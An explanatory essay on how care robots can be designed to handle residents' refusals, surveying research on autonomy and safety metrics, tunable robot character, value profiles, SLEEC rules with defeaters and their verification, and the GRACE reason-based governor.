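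Over 1,809 runs, the first measure of safety wrongly counted all the time a resident spent disoriented as unsafe, even when a nurse was with her. This gave the absurd result that calling a nurse immediately looked worse than waiting for five prompts to fail. When the measure counted only the time without a nurse, calling one immediately was safer, as expected. A designer who had written the first formula straight into a robot might never have noticed the mistake.

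Autonomy is harder to correct in this way. Shaukat, Põder and colleagues, in *Ethical Compliance Quantification*, tried two measures of lost autonomy and two of safety, and in each pair the results moved in opposite directions when the watch gave more prompts before calling a nurse:

| What the simulation measures | Effect of more prompts before calling a nurse |
|---|---|
| Share of time that a nurse guides the resident | Less autonomy lost |
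| Number of prompts plus number of times a nurse guides the resident | More autonomy lost |
| Number of moments when the resident is lost and gets no help | Less safe |
| Average time the resident takes to regain her bearings | Safer |

Suppose a nurse guides a resident for six minutes of an hour. The resident loses 10 percent of her autonomy by the first measure and has one intervention by the second. If four prompts from the watch guide her instead, she loses no autonomy by the first measure but has four interventions by the second. Common sense was enough to find the error in the safety formula, but it can't settle which of these is worse, because some residents would find a nurse's arm more intrusive and others would find a buzzing watch more intrusive.

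Measuring autonomy by how little time a resident spends being guided also counts neglect as autonomy. A resident who wanders the corridors for an hour, looking for her room and wishing that somebody would help, gets a perfect score. Shaukat and colleagues found that residents scored higher on this measure without a watch, because the nurses mostly did not know that they were lost.

The measure also does not record whether she wanted the guidance. Schicktanz and colleagues identified one group of people with dementia who would accept directions but did not want the device to inform anyone else or limit where they could go. Another group accepted tracking and alerts, partly to relieve their caregivers. Calling a nurse would follow the second group's wishes but not the first's, yet the formula would count the minutes the same way for both. The researchers conclude that no single set of values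 suits everyone. They also note that preferences stay fixed in their simulation, although real preferences change as dementia progresses and people get used to a device.

For the resident who walks without her frame, a designer could have the simulation count each minute the robot blocks her as a harm, which would at least count in favour of letting her walk. But if the robot blocks her once, for a minute, and she gives up her afternoon walks for good, the simulation records only that minute, because the robot isn't blocking her during the hours she then spends in her chair.

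### When a simulated patient cannot resent being told what to do

Newer simulations try to include a person's reactions. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance* (Yuan, Hasnaeen and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated robot caregiver trained to help a simulated person with dementia do tasks such as shopping. The robot can do nothing, encourage the person, or give a hint or a direct instruction. A probabilistic model tracks whether the person is forgetful, confused, angry or disengaged, and a language model turns those states into the person's words and behavior.

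The probabilities make a refusal unlikely. After a direct instruction, a confused person has only a 5 percent chance of staying confused. The instruction has no effect on anger or disengagement, so the simulated person never gets angry at being told what to do. After encouragement, an angry person has only a 5 percent chance of still being angry at the next step. Real people can react differently. Schicktanz and colleagues cite a system that prompted people with dementia to wash their hands and provoked fear and anger in some cases.

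Yuan and colleagues also count anger and disengagement, including stopping the task, as breakdowns in performance that call for help. The robot can't distinguish between a person who stops because she doesn't want to go on and one who has lost track of what she was doing.

People who know how patients behave can help find such errors. *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living* (2026) lets people with experience of dementia care choose a stage of dementia and a task, play the caregiver, and give ratings and feedback. They could point out when a simulated patient is implausibly easy to placate. They would find it harder to judge whether a particular resident would rather risk a fall than use her walking frame, since that depends on her rather than on her stage of dementia.

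## A medication robot whose character can be tuned

A robot with one fixed set of priorities will suit some residents badly. In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024), Rajitha Ramanayake and Vivek Nallur, computer scientists at University College Dublin, propose a medication robot whose priorities, which they call its character, can be adjusted. The robot has fixed rules, but it may break one if both its character settings and a care expert's judgments of similar cases support doing so. Ramanayake and Nallur tested the design in simulation.

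### Breaking a rule to help someone

They call this pro-social rule bending, an idea from Morrison's 2006 research on people who break rules to do their jobs well. For example, a care worker might let a visitor stay past closing time because a resident is frightened.

The design also draws on virtue ethics, which judges a person's character rather than single acts and holds that people learn to act well by observing good people. Three numbers represent the robot's character, and the expert's judgments serve as the good example. This is a very simplified version of virtue, and Ramanayake and Nallur accept that virtue itself is "imprecise and uncodifiable".

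Ramanayake and Nallur first tried rule bending on a privacy problem. In *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment*, they simulated a robot that follows a resident around her home to record her daily activities. She tells it not to follow her into the bathroom, where she spends ten minutes on average. In one run, she never came out. A robot that always kept to its rules never went in. Another, which added up scores for her autonomy, her wellbeing and its own battery level, went in more than two hours after the start of the run. The rule-bending robot went in after she had been there for about 15 minutes.

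In another run she took 20 minutes and was fine, but the robot went in anyway. Ramanayake and Nallur acknowledge that this violated her autonomy for no gain. They had set the robot's preference for wellbeing at 9 out of 10 and its preference for autonomy at 3. It could only stay outside, go in, or go and recharge, so it couldn't knock first, as a care worker would have.

### How the medication robot decides

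When the medication robot reminds a resident to take a drug, she can snooze or acknowledge the reminder. If she acknowledges it but does not take the drug, the robot can remind her again, record the missed dose in a log that an off-site care worker reviews several times a week, or alert the care worker at once.

The older person has no way to tell the robot that she is refusing her medication. The robot can only infer a refusal when she acknowledges a reminder but doesn't take the tablet, which could equally mean that she forgot.

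The program is an ethical governor that checks each option against two rules:

1. The robot must not disobey the resident's instructions.
2. If she acknowledges a reminder and does not take the drug, the robot must report it to the care worker.

It also scores each option for its effect on her autonomy:

| Robot's action | Autonomy score |
|---|---|
| Obeys an instruction | 1 |
| Only records the missed dose | 0.5 |
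| Acts when she has given no instruction | 0 |
| Reminds her again | −0.1 × number of follow-ups so far |
| Reports her, or disobeys an instruction | −0.7 |
| Physically restrains her | −1 |

Recording gets a positive score because the program treats her skipping the dose as intentional. Reporting gets as bad a score as disobeying her outright or giving a seventh follow-up reminder. Hooker and Kim, by contrast, denied that a report alone affects autonomy.

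The wellbeing score depends on how important the drug is and how many doses in a row she has missed. The program describes the possible outcomes with a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve that here starts at −1, the worst outcome. It uses the most likely value as the score. For a dose that the robot only records, this works out as:

wellbeing = (α − 1) × β − 1, where β = e^(−2.65 − d/2) + 0.01

Here α is 10 for a drug of low importance, 4.5 for medium and 1.65 for high, and d is the number of consecutive missed doses, including this one. The formula gives these scores, which the program approximates in steps of 0.05:

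| Importance of the drug | First missed dose | Third missed dose in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Low (a painkiller) | −0.52 | −0.77 |
| Medium (a blood pressure drug) | −0.82 | −0.91 |
| High (insulin) | −0.97 | −0.98 |

Reporting gets the same score with a plus sign, as though a report always undid the harm.

Expert opinion comes from one care practitioner with more than ten years' experience. This person judged whether the robot's behavior was acceptable in each of a set of cases, though another practitioner might have judged them differently. The program also stores which value each judgment was meant to serve. In a new situation, it finds the three most similar cases and takes a vote, giving closer cases more weight. Staff can look up the cases behind any decision, which makes the robot easier to correct than one that runs on a neural network.

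The character consists of a preference for autonomy, a preference for wellbeing, and a willingness to take risks. It affects the outcome only when the rules and the expert's cases disagree:

| Expert's cases | Rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Permitted | The robot may do it |
| Unacceptable | Forbidden | The robot may not do it |
| Acceptable | Forbidden | The robot may do it only if it fits the character |
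| Unacceptable | Permitted | The robot may do it unless it conflicts with the character |

The robot can bend a rule only if the action meets a threshold on each value. The action must score at least (10 − preference) ÷ 10 on the value the expert had in mind, and at least (preference − 10) ÷ 10 on the other. Its risk must also stay within a limit. This limit rises steeply with the robot's willingness to take risks, from about 0.2 at a setting of 5 to 1 at a setting of 10.

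Suppose a care home sets the autonomy preference at 8 and the wellbeing preference at 3. A resident misses a painkiller, and the expert's cases support recording this without reporting it, out of respect for her autonomy. Only recording it scores 0.5 on autonomy, above the threshold of 0.2, and −0.52 on wellbeing, above the threshold of −0.7. If the risk is also acceptable, the robot can skip the report that its rules require.

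If the home raises the wellbeing preference to 6, the wellbeing threshold becomes −0.4, and the robot can no longer just record the dose. It can't report her either, because the expert's cases oppose this and a score of −0.7 is too low for a robot with an autonomy preference of 8. So it keeps reminding her.

For insulin, a score of −0.97 falls below the threshold even when the wellbeing preference is 1. If 1 is the lowest setting, as it was for the bathroom robot, the robot could not merely record a missed dose, whatever its character.

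### Four characters and six missed doses

Ramanayake and Nallur compared four characters:

- cautious autonomy, with a strong preference for autonomy and very little willingness to take risks;
- bold autonomy, with the same preference and a high willingness to take risks;
- moderate, with middling settings that lean slightly toward autonomy;
- wellbeing, with a strong preference for wellbeing and a high willingness to take risks.

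In every run, the simulated resident keeps snoozing and acknowledging reminders without taking the drug. Two ethicists gave the ratings in brackets, on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). "Reports later" means the robot reminds her again before reporting.

| Importance of drug, earlier missed doses | Cautious autonomy | Bold autonomy | Moderate | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
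| Low, none | Keeps reminding (3, 3) | Records (4, 5) | Records (4, 4) | Reports later (4, 3) |
| Low, two | Keeps reminding (3, 3) | Records (4, 4) | Keeps reminding (3, 2) | Reports at once (3, 4) |
| Medium, none | Reports later (4, 5) | Reports later (4, 5) | Reports later (4, 4) | Reports at once (4, 3) |
| Medium, two | Reports at once (5, 3) | Reports at once (5, 3) | Reports at once (4, 4) | Reports at once (5, 5) |
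| High, none | Reports at once (4, 4) | Reports at once (5, 4) | Reports at once (5, 5) | Reports at once (5, 5) |
| High, two | Reports at once (5, 5) | Reports at once (5, 4) | Reports at once (5, 4) | Reports at once (5, 5) |

Whatever its character, the robot reports the resident at once when missing the drug could be fatal, because the expert's cases agree with the rule. It does the same when she has already missed two doses of a drug of medium importance. The settings change the robot's behavior only in the other three cases, and they determine whether it reports her at all only when the drug is of low importance.

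All four robots therefore respond in the same way to a resident who has decided, with full understanding, to stop taking insulin. This is defensible if the care worker who gets the message listens to her. But a resident who puts her independence first would find the settings useless for the refusal she cares about most.

The moderate character received the lowest rating, and its behavior shows how a compromise between two values can serve neither. After two missed doses of an unimportant drug, recording a third missed dose would have reduced her wellbeing too much and reporting it would have reduced her autonomy too much, so the robot kept asking her to take the drug.

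Thirty-seven of the 48 ratings were a 4 or a 5, but Ramanayake and Nallur had asked the ethicists to consider the robot's character as well as its rules and the expert's opinion. When the resident had missed two doses of the medium drug, all four robots did the same thing, yet one ethicist gave the wellbeing robot a 5 and both autonomy robots a 3. The ethicist expected a robot set to favour autonomy so strongly to override the expert. The ratings therefore partly measure whether each robot acted in line with its settings, and can't show which settings would suit a particular resident.

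Ramanayake and Nallur say that they deliberately simplified the system and do not intend it for real use. That, they say, would require more precise rules, better measures of wellbeing and a better-researched model of character. They also point out that no combination of settings would make the robot record a missed blood pressure tablet but immediately report a missed painkiller. A resident might want this if she had agreed with her doctor to stop the blood pressure drug but wanted staff to know at once when she forgot her painkiller, because untreated pain keeps her in bed.

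Staff could handle such exceptions by adding cases to the expert's collection, which is the other way to tune the robot. New cases can change the robot's behavior in one situation without affecting others, as long as the new behavior still fits the character. They are also harder for a resident to notice than a change to one of three numbers.

### On whose behalf the robot acts

Ramanayake and Nallur let the person or organization with authority to set up the bathroom robot choose its character. In a care home this would probably be the management, although the robot's behavior mostly affects the resident.

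In *Technology as Moral Proxy* (2015), the philosopher Jason Millar gives a reason to object, using the example of an implanted defibrillator, which tries to restart a patient's heart when it fails. Turning the device off carries out a decision not to resuscitate. Millar calls such a device a moral proxy because it acts on behalf of whoever chose the setting. If a manufacturer or doctor chose it without the patient, they made a decision about her life that belonged to her. Millar considers this paternalistic even if the setting happens to match her wishes.

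Millar wants designers to explain morally important modes and require users to switch them on themselves, instead of relying on defaults. A patient might change a setting by accident, in haste or while confused. Millar accepts safeguards against accidents but doubts that anyone should prevent a user's deliberate and competent choices. By this standard, a resident who understands the consequences should be able to set the medication robot to record her missed doses without reporting them to anyone.

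Many people seem to think that whether a care robot should obey depends on who owns it. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports a poll with 325 responses by the Open Roboethics Initiative, a think tank. In one question, Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic whose doctor has told her to quit drinking, orders her care robot to fetch a drink. More than three quarters of respondents thought that the robot should obey at least sometimes if the patient owned it, but fewer than half did if somebody else owned it. When asked directly whether ownership should matter, respondents split evenly.

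The respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent the public. Still, ownership is a poor way to decide who controls a robot in a care home. The home or a relative will usually have bought it, so the residents who depend on it would have the least say.

Makers and regulators also see the risk differently from a resident. Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks whether designers should treat a robot's choices like the individual choices people used to face, or consider the combined effects of all robots of that type. Suppose 10,000 residents each skip a tablet, and skipping it carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a stroke. Each resident could reasonably ignore the risk. A maker who considers all 10,000 expects about one stroke and may set every robot to report skipped tablets, although nearly all the reports will be unnecessary.

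### Recording a person's ethics in a profile

One way to put the resident in charge is to record her values and have the robot apply them. Researchers at the University of L'Aquila and their colleagues have developed such value profiles for robots and other software. They use the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard ethics, the laws and regulations that everyone must follow, and soft ethics, the choices that remain open within them. In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) argue that a system should keep updating its record of people's soft ethical preferences while it is in use, because these preferences change and designers cannot foresee them all.

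How much a resident can decide depends on what counts as hard ethics. Autili and colleagues include safety requirements in it. A regulator could reasonably use these to forbid physical force and require the robot to call for help after a fall. If the regulator also classed every missed dose as a safety matter, the resident would have almost nothing left to decide.

The L'Aquila group has tested profiles on conflicts between users. Memon, Filippone and colleagues (2025), in *RobEthiChor*, had pairs of robots negotiate over a shared resource, such as an elevator, on behalf of users who had graded their priorities. The robots reached agreement in more than 73 percent of the scenarios. Reichert, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots*, put the negotiation inside a single robot. In their example, the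 robot is guiding Alice, who has a small child and urgently needs a bathroom, when Bob, who is elderly, asks the way to the pharmacy. Each has rated from 1 to 5 how much priority different groups deserve:

| Whose profile | Alice's claim (small child + urgency) | Bob's claim (elderly) |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's | 4 + 3 = 7 | 2 |
| Bob's | 5 + 3 = 8 | 4 |

Bob's own values favor Alice, so the robot continues to help her. When a negotiation fails, the robot uses a built-in rule such as first come, first served.

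This is a fair way to settle who goes first, but a refusal is a different kind of problem. Alice's and Bob's profiles describe how they think a robot should treat other people. A resident who refuses a tablet needs a profile that covers how she wants the robot to treat her, such as how many reminders she will accept and whom it may tell. Nobody else is competing for the robot's help, so there may be no other profile to reconcile with hers.

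Such a profile is also hard to fill in. In *Exosoul*, Alfieri, Inverardi and colleagues (2022) tried to derive ethical profiles from a questionnaire about personality and moral outlook. Their 317 participants, whose average age was about 20, fell into two groups, which the researchers named "virtuous" (210 people) and "opportunist" (107). The groups differed in how often they reported violating privacy, infringing copyright and taking precautions online. These results don't show whether someone would want a nurse to know about a missed dose. A care robot that treated a resident according to her group would also repeat, on a smaller scale, the problem of a single rule set by experts.

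*Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world* (Inverardi and Troquard, 2026) proposes asking people what they would do in realistic dilemmas and why. The reasons could help here, since a resident who says "I don't want my daughter to worry" may object to a call to her family but not a call to the nurse. For a resident with dementia, a profile might have to rely on values recorded before her illness.

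Menon, Carta and colleagues ask groups instead of individuals about a robot's priorities. *Improving Public Engagement with Ethical Complexities of Assistive Robots* describes the workshops they developed, in which teams of 4 to 10 people invent situations where a robot's principles conflict, swap them with another team, and use a toy similar to Jenga to agree on priorities. The researchers worry that makers otherwise hear mainly from early adopters of technology, who tend to be young, male, educated and wealthy. They cite a survey on the acceptance of social robots in which only 5 percent of respondents were over 55. The researchers also built a digital version for people who can't or won't attend a workshop. This approach can give older people a say in the default settings, but a resident who disagrees with the group still needs a way to change them.

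### What can go wrong with a dial

Disagreements like the one Schicktanz and colleagues found over tracking and alerts are a strong reason to give a robot adjustable settings, because otherwise its designer decides for everyone.

Vanderelst and Winfield recommended that users and engineers should not be able to adjust a robot's ethics, after changing one line of code made their robot aggressive. The medication robot is less exposed to this danger because its character settings only affect how readily it departs from its rules, so changing the autonomy preference cannot make it hostile. Someone who can edit the expert's cases has more influence over its behavior, although the rules and the character still limit what new cases can do.

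Pressure on the resident is a more ordinary danger. A short-staffed home might prefer a robot that only records missed doses, and an anxious family might prefer one that reports everything. Either could persuade a resident to "choose" the setting they want, particularly if she relies on them for other help. The setting would then look like her decision. If she later had a stroke after weeks of unreported refusals, the home and the maker could both cite her choice in their defence, even though they had designed the options.

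Maas argues in *Freedom in the Digital Age* that the developers of healthcare AI dominate the people who use it, partly because of who holds the power to make decisions and partly because of wider social structures. Developers keep that power when they add settings, because they still choose what people can adjust. In the medication robot, staff can change the weight given to autonomy, but the resident still has only two replies to a reminder, neither of which is a refusal.

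### An approved menu and a way to object

Ng (2026), in *Designing for Disagreement*, proposes a middle course between a hidden default and settings that anyone can change. Ng calls it bounded calibration with contestability, and designed it for robots that run on language models and must decide whom to help first. It works in three stages:

1. The organization that deploys the robot approves a short menu of modes, such as "urgent needs first" or "first come, first served", and excludes discriminatory ones.
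2. Authorized staff choose a mode for a period of time, with limits on how often they can change it. The robot tells people which mode is active whenever it makes them wait.
3. Anyone who has to wait can challenge that particular decision and ask for a member of staff, but cannot change the mode.

In Ng's example, a robot in a busy station meets a tourist who wants directions and a distressed person who has lost a wallet. It helps the distressed person first, tells the tourist that urgent needs take priority, and promises to return. If the tourist objects, the robot briefly explains its decision and can pass the complaint to staff. It also logs the mode, the objection and the outcome for review.

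Ng argues that leaving the settings entirely to users would invite coercion and shift the burden onto people who have little time to decide. The proposal also guards against blaming people for outcomes they had little control over. Ng has not tested the proposal, and warns that the complaints channel may be harder for some people to use.

The proposal needs changes before it could work for refusals. In the station, staff choose the mode because favoring one traveler makes another wait. A resident's refusal mainly affects her, so the case for letting her choose from the approved menu is much stronger, with staff choosing for her only if she lacks the capacity. Her menu might offer "record only", "remind me once, then record" and "tell the nurse", with a separate choice for each drug. This menu would also allow the combination that Ramanayake and Nallur's settings cannot produce.

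The resident would also need a chance to object before the robot reports her. The tourist loses a few minutes and can still get directions after complaining, but a resident cannot undo the disclosure once the nurse has the message. The robot would have to tell her what it is about to send and to whom, and give her time to object whenever the drug allows a delay. Someone other than the person who chose the mode should then hear her objection. For a missed dose of insulin there may be no time for this, so she and her doctor would need to decide beforehand what the robot should do.

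## Rules with written exceptions: a dressing robot and a reason-based governor

Designers can write exceptions for particular drugs or situations into a robot's rules instead of adjusting its character. Researchers at the University of York and elsewhere have developed a method for writing such rules, called SLEEC rules because they cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms.

A SLEEC rule has the form "when X, do Y, unless Z". The part after "unless", called a defeater, names a circumstance in which the rule does not apply, and it can give the robot something else to do. A rule can have several defeaters, and if more than one applies, the robot follows the last of those.

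### From a principle to a curtain

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, set out the method using a robot that helps someone dress at home. The robot can understand speech, watch the person through cameras, open and close the curtains, and call a remote support team. Users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers write its rules together in five stages:

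1. They choose the principles that matter for this robot, starting from Ross's seven duties and adding others such as autonomy and privacy.
2. They find something concrete to stand for each principle and match it to what the robot can do. Assent, for instance, stands for autonomy, and the robot can hear a yes or a no. This produces the first drafts of the rules.
3. They look for ways in which each draft could harm other principles.
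4. Where principles conflict, they decide which matters more in that situation.
5. They write the decision into the rule as a defeater, then take the longer rule back to stage 3.

One rule began as an instruction to open the curtains whenever the user asks. It then gained two defeaters, the second of which is an exception to the first:

| Part of the rule | Favors | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
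| When the user asks for the curtains to be open, open them | Autonomy | Privacy |
| Unless she is undressed: keep them closed and tell her why | Privacy, explanation | Autonomy, psychological health |
| Unless she is highly distressed: open them | Autonomy, psychological health | Privacy |

Suppose a half-dressed woman asks for daylight. The robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. She calmly refuses this protection, saying that the window looks onto an empty field. The second defeater does not cover a calm objection, so the curtains stay closed. The robot would open them if she became upset enough, but it does not open them when she gives a good reason, even though the privacy it is protecting is her own.

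The remedy is easy to see, which is an advantage of the format. Someone could add "unless she says she does not mind being seen". Townsend and colleagues suggest an exception for when the lights are off at night, and a separate rule about closing the curtains before dressing does not apply on the third floor or above.

### A fall, a refusal and a smoke alarm

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, apply the method to a prototype home robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. Two of its rules concern calling for help:

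- Smoke rule: when the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- Fall rule: when someone is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless she does not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

If a resident slides off her chair and tells the robot not to call anyone, the fall rule stops it from calling. The rule protects her refusal more firmly than EthEl's principle would, because no estimate of harm can outweigh the refusal.

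Software that checks the rules found two faults. First, if the smoke alarm sounds one minute after she refuses, the smoke rule requires a call by minute three, but the fall rule forbids one until minute four. Second, the fall rule stops the robot from calling for an unconscious person who urgently needs help, because that person cannot assent.

The revised rule forbids the call for only 1 minute, and only if the person is responsive and does not assent. The robot would check whether she is responsive by asking if she is okay and looking for a response. Unresponsiveness is another exception to an exception, because it cancels the block for lack of assent.

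Shortening the ban removes the clash with the smoke rule, because the robot always has at least a minute left to respond to the alarm. But it also shortens the time the robot must respect a refusal, even when there is no fire. After one minute, the fall rule neither requires nor forbids a call, so the robot could call emergency services against the wishes of an alert woman who is waiting for her daughter to help her up. An exception for smoke alarms would have removed the clash and kept the full four minutes. Calinescu and colleagues give the alarm priority when they describe how the robot would run, which makes the shorter ban look unnecessary.

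The rule also treats a responsive person who has not assented as if she had refused. The robot therefore treats a dazed woman who answers "What happened?" the same as someone who has firmly refused.

### What the checking software can find

One checking method, which Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) present in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, compares rules two at a time. Another examines the whole set. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, translate the rules into logic and have a program search for possible sequences of events. The program looks for four kinds of defect:

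- Conflict: a situation can arise in which a rule applies but the robot cannot obey it without breaking another. For example, one rule requires the curtains to open within 40 minutes, and ten minutes later another forbids opening them for 30 minutes.
- Redundancy: no sequence of events breaks this rule while obeying all the others. A rule to call support within five minutes of a smoke alarm adds nothing to one that allows two minutes.
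- Excessive restriction: the rules prevent something that the robot must be able to do, such as calling for help for an unconscious person.
- Insufficiency: the robot can obey every rule and still cause an outcome that the rule writers wanted to prevent.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 233 rules from nine projects, including care robots and drones that detect tree disease. They found 62 defects, about one for every four rules. That is a high rate for rules written by experts, and it shows how hard predicting the interactions between exceptions is. The Andersons' learned principle contained contradictions that this kind of search could have exposed.

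Software can also check a robot's design against its rules. In an example from Calinescu and colleagues, engineers let the robot finish fetching ingredients before it responded to a fall. The checker produced a sequence of events in which five minutes passed before the call, one minute more than the fall rule allows.

The checks for restriction and insufficiency depend on people listing what must remain possible and what must never happen. Another rule requires the dressing robot to start dressing the user within 10 minutes of a request, unless the curtains are open. Feng and colleagues mention a claustrophobic patient who insists on keeping the curtains open. The robot could leave her in her nightdress all day without breaking that rule. The software would report this as insufficiency only if someone had listed it as a concern.

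### When the user refuses medicine

A rule set can pass all these checks and still fail to match what its writers intended. Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, wrote SLEEC rules for a robot whose user refuses medicine. In plain words, the code for these rules is:

- Critical medicine: give the medicine and call support within 1 minute, unless its urgency is below medium, in which case do this within 2 hours.
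- Non-critical medicine: count the refusal, unless the count has reached ten, in which case call support and reset the counter.

Their explanation of the first rule differs from the code. In the explanation, the robot waits two hours before acting, and this delay applies to medicines of moderate as well as low urgency. For a medicine of moderate urgency, the user therefore has two hours to reconsider under the explanation but only one minute under the code. A search for conflicts would miss this difference because the coded rules are consistent with each other, but a reader can find it by comparing the explanation with the code.

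The content of the critical rule is a bigger problem. Giving medicine to someone who has refused it goes much further than any of EthEl's messages, and the rule lacks the obvious defeater, "unless she has the capacity to decide and understands the risk". Meier and colleagues pointed out that the law already protects such refusals.

Townsend and colleagues offer the rules as an illustration and leave interviews with doctors, nurses and carers to future work. They stress that people make the moral choice and the robot only carries it out. They also recommend John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", which asks people to choose rules without knowing what position they will be in. Someone choosing this way might turn out to be the person refusing insulin, so they would have good reason to ask for the missing defeater.

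### GRACE: ranking the reasons

In a SLEEC rule, the order of the defeaters determines which reason wins. GRACE, short for Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt, stores each reason separately and ranks them. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, designed it to constrain almost any AI system, including a language model. It has three parts:

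- The moral module holds the reasons and works out which types of action they permit.
- The decision-making module contains the AI that acts, and chooses the most useful action of a permitted type.
- The guard checks the chosen action and blocks it if it does not fit.

A moral advisor outside the system corrects its mistakes. The advisor could be a user, a human overseer or an expert committee.

The reasons take the form of default rules, which Jahn and colleagues adapted from the work of the philosopher John Horty. A default rule links a kind of fact to a kind of action that the fact favors. Like a prima facie duty, it holds unless a stronger rule defeats it. Priorities rank the rules by strength, but some pairs may have no ranking.

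Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary AI therapist that starts with two default rules. The privacy rule is to protect sensitive information, and the wish rule is to follow any wish that the patient expresses. The wish rule has priority, so if a patient asked the therapist to tell his sister where he was, it could do so. The example then proceeds as follows:

1. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is sensitive, and he has expressed no wish, so only the privacy rule applies. The moral module requires the AI to protect his location. This prevents the AI from getting effective help, and it does nothing.
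2. The advisor objects that the AI should have reported a foreseeable harm. The moral module adds this as a third default rule and ranks it above every rule that applied in the case, which here means only the privacy rule.
3. The patient sends the same message but adds a request not to intervene. All three rules now apply. The harm rule defeats the privacy rule, but it has no ranking against the wish rule. The moral module therefore permits the AI either to report the danger or to respect the patient's wish.
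4. The AI chooses between them, perhaps by estimating the risk or the chance that an intervention would work. If it decides to make a call, the guard can check that the number belongs to an emergency service.

The correction settles what to do about private information but leaves open how to respond to the refusal. The part of the system whose reasoning is hardest to inspect must then make the most difficult decision, although Jahn and colleagues designed GRACE to make moral reasoning open to inspection.

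The advisor could correct the system again, but this would affect many other cases because the priorities rank general rules. Suppose the AI respects the patient's wish and the advisor says it should have reported the danger. The same procedure would rank the harm rule above the wish rule in every case. A care robot with these rules would report a resident who skipped a painkiller and asked it to tell nobody, since her pain is also a foreseeable harm. If the advisor ranked the rules the other way, a suicidal patient could prevent any report by asking for silence.

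To avoid both results, the advisor would need to give a narrower reason, such as a foreseeable risk of death. GenEth's ethicist handled a similar problem by widening a scale, but here the advisor would put the difference into words as a new default rule. Jahn and colleagues mention two early implementations, but they have not yet tested how well GRACE learns from real human advisors.

### Disputing a reason instead of a number

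In MedEthEx, one extra point for autonomy could reverse the advice. A written exception has to state what that point represents, such as "she knows that she could die without the drug", so a resident, her daughter or a nurse can object that it is false or should not matter. Recording the same loss twice changed the answer in Pontier and Hoorn's weighted totals, but it doesn't affect whether a written exception applies.

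The disadvantage is that a robot cannot weigh a consideration that nobody wrote down. Townsend and colleagues accept that no list of defeaters can be complete. In an unforeseen case, the robot follows the first part of the rule, so how the rule begins matters a great deal. Under the curtain rule, the robot starts by doing what the user asks, but under the rule for critical medicine, it starts by giving her what she has refused. If the robot can only send a message, the rule may reasonably start from "tell the nurse" and add exceptions. If it can give medicine by force, the rule should start from "accept the refusal", because a forgotten exception would otherwise lead to an assault.

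If the people writing the rules never agree, Calinescu and colleagues would cancel the robot, and they count this as a good outcome. This is stricter than the Andersons' policy, which keeps machines from deciding where ethicists disagree but would still let a home use a robot that left those decisions to staff.

Even a well-written exception works only if the robot recognizes when it applies. The dressing robot would use machine learning to detect distress from speech and facial expressions. Someone whose Parkinson's disease limits her facial expressions could be very distressed without triggering the exception, and the robot would keep her curtains closed. The checking software cannot detect this error, because it takes "highly distressed" as given, either true or false. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues verified a robot's ethical rules in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning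 for Robots*. They acknowledge a similar limit, arguing that such a proof can show that a robot acts for the right reasons, given what it believes, but not that it always does the right thing.

In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) propose expressing SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be partly true. A robot could then treat a resident as 0.6 distressed instead of either distressed or not. This suits emotions, which vary by degree, but someone still has to decide how much distress is enough to open the curtains, and the rule would again depend on a number that is hard to dispute.

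Another rule requires the dressing robot to tell the user when it is using emotion recognition. If she objects and staff turn that feature off, the robot can no longer detect the distress that would make it open the curtains. An exception based on her words, such as "unless she asks again after hearing the reason", would work without monitoring her emotions, and she would not have to become upset to have the curtains opened.

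## Language models as the judge of a refusal

Suppose a resident refuses her pill, saying, "Not the blue one, it makes me dizzy, and my daughter's coming at eleven." EthEl would register a refusal and wait for the harm score to rise. A robot with written rules would need an exception for dizziness. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text, can respond to everything she said, even if nobody planned for that reply. It could ask how bad the dizziness is, offer to come back after the visit, or tell the nurse about the side effect.

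Designers who use a language model don't have to list the robot's duties or score the refusal, and the robot can explain its decision in ordinary words. But the model still has to choose when the resident's wishes conflict with her health. The priority it gives to each depends on its training, and nobody set that priority explicitly. Staff can't look it up the way they could look up a clause in MedEthEx, so researchers have to infer it from the model's choices.

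### From speech to action

Qiu, Liu and Hao (2026), in *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care*, review care robots that run on language models or on related models that also process images. Most of these robots hold conversations but can do little physically without help. A robot of this kind might handle the tablet in four steps:

1. Speech recognition software turns the resident's words into text. Some newer models take in sound and video directly.
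2. The robot's software adds a prompt, which is text that the designers wrote in advance. It can describe the robot's role, the rules to follow, and the "tools" available, meaning actions that the model can call on, such as messaging the nurse.
3. The model produces a reply, a call to one of the tools, or both.
4. Other software speaks the reply and carries out the action.

The tools can include physical movement. In Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2, a reasoning model plans the task and calls a separate model to move the robot's body (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*).

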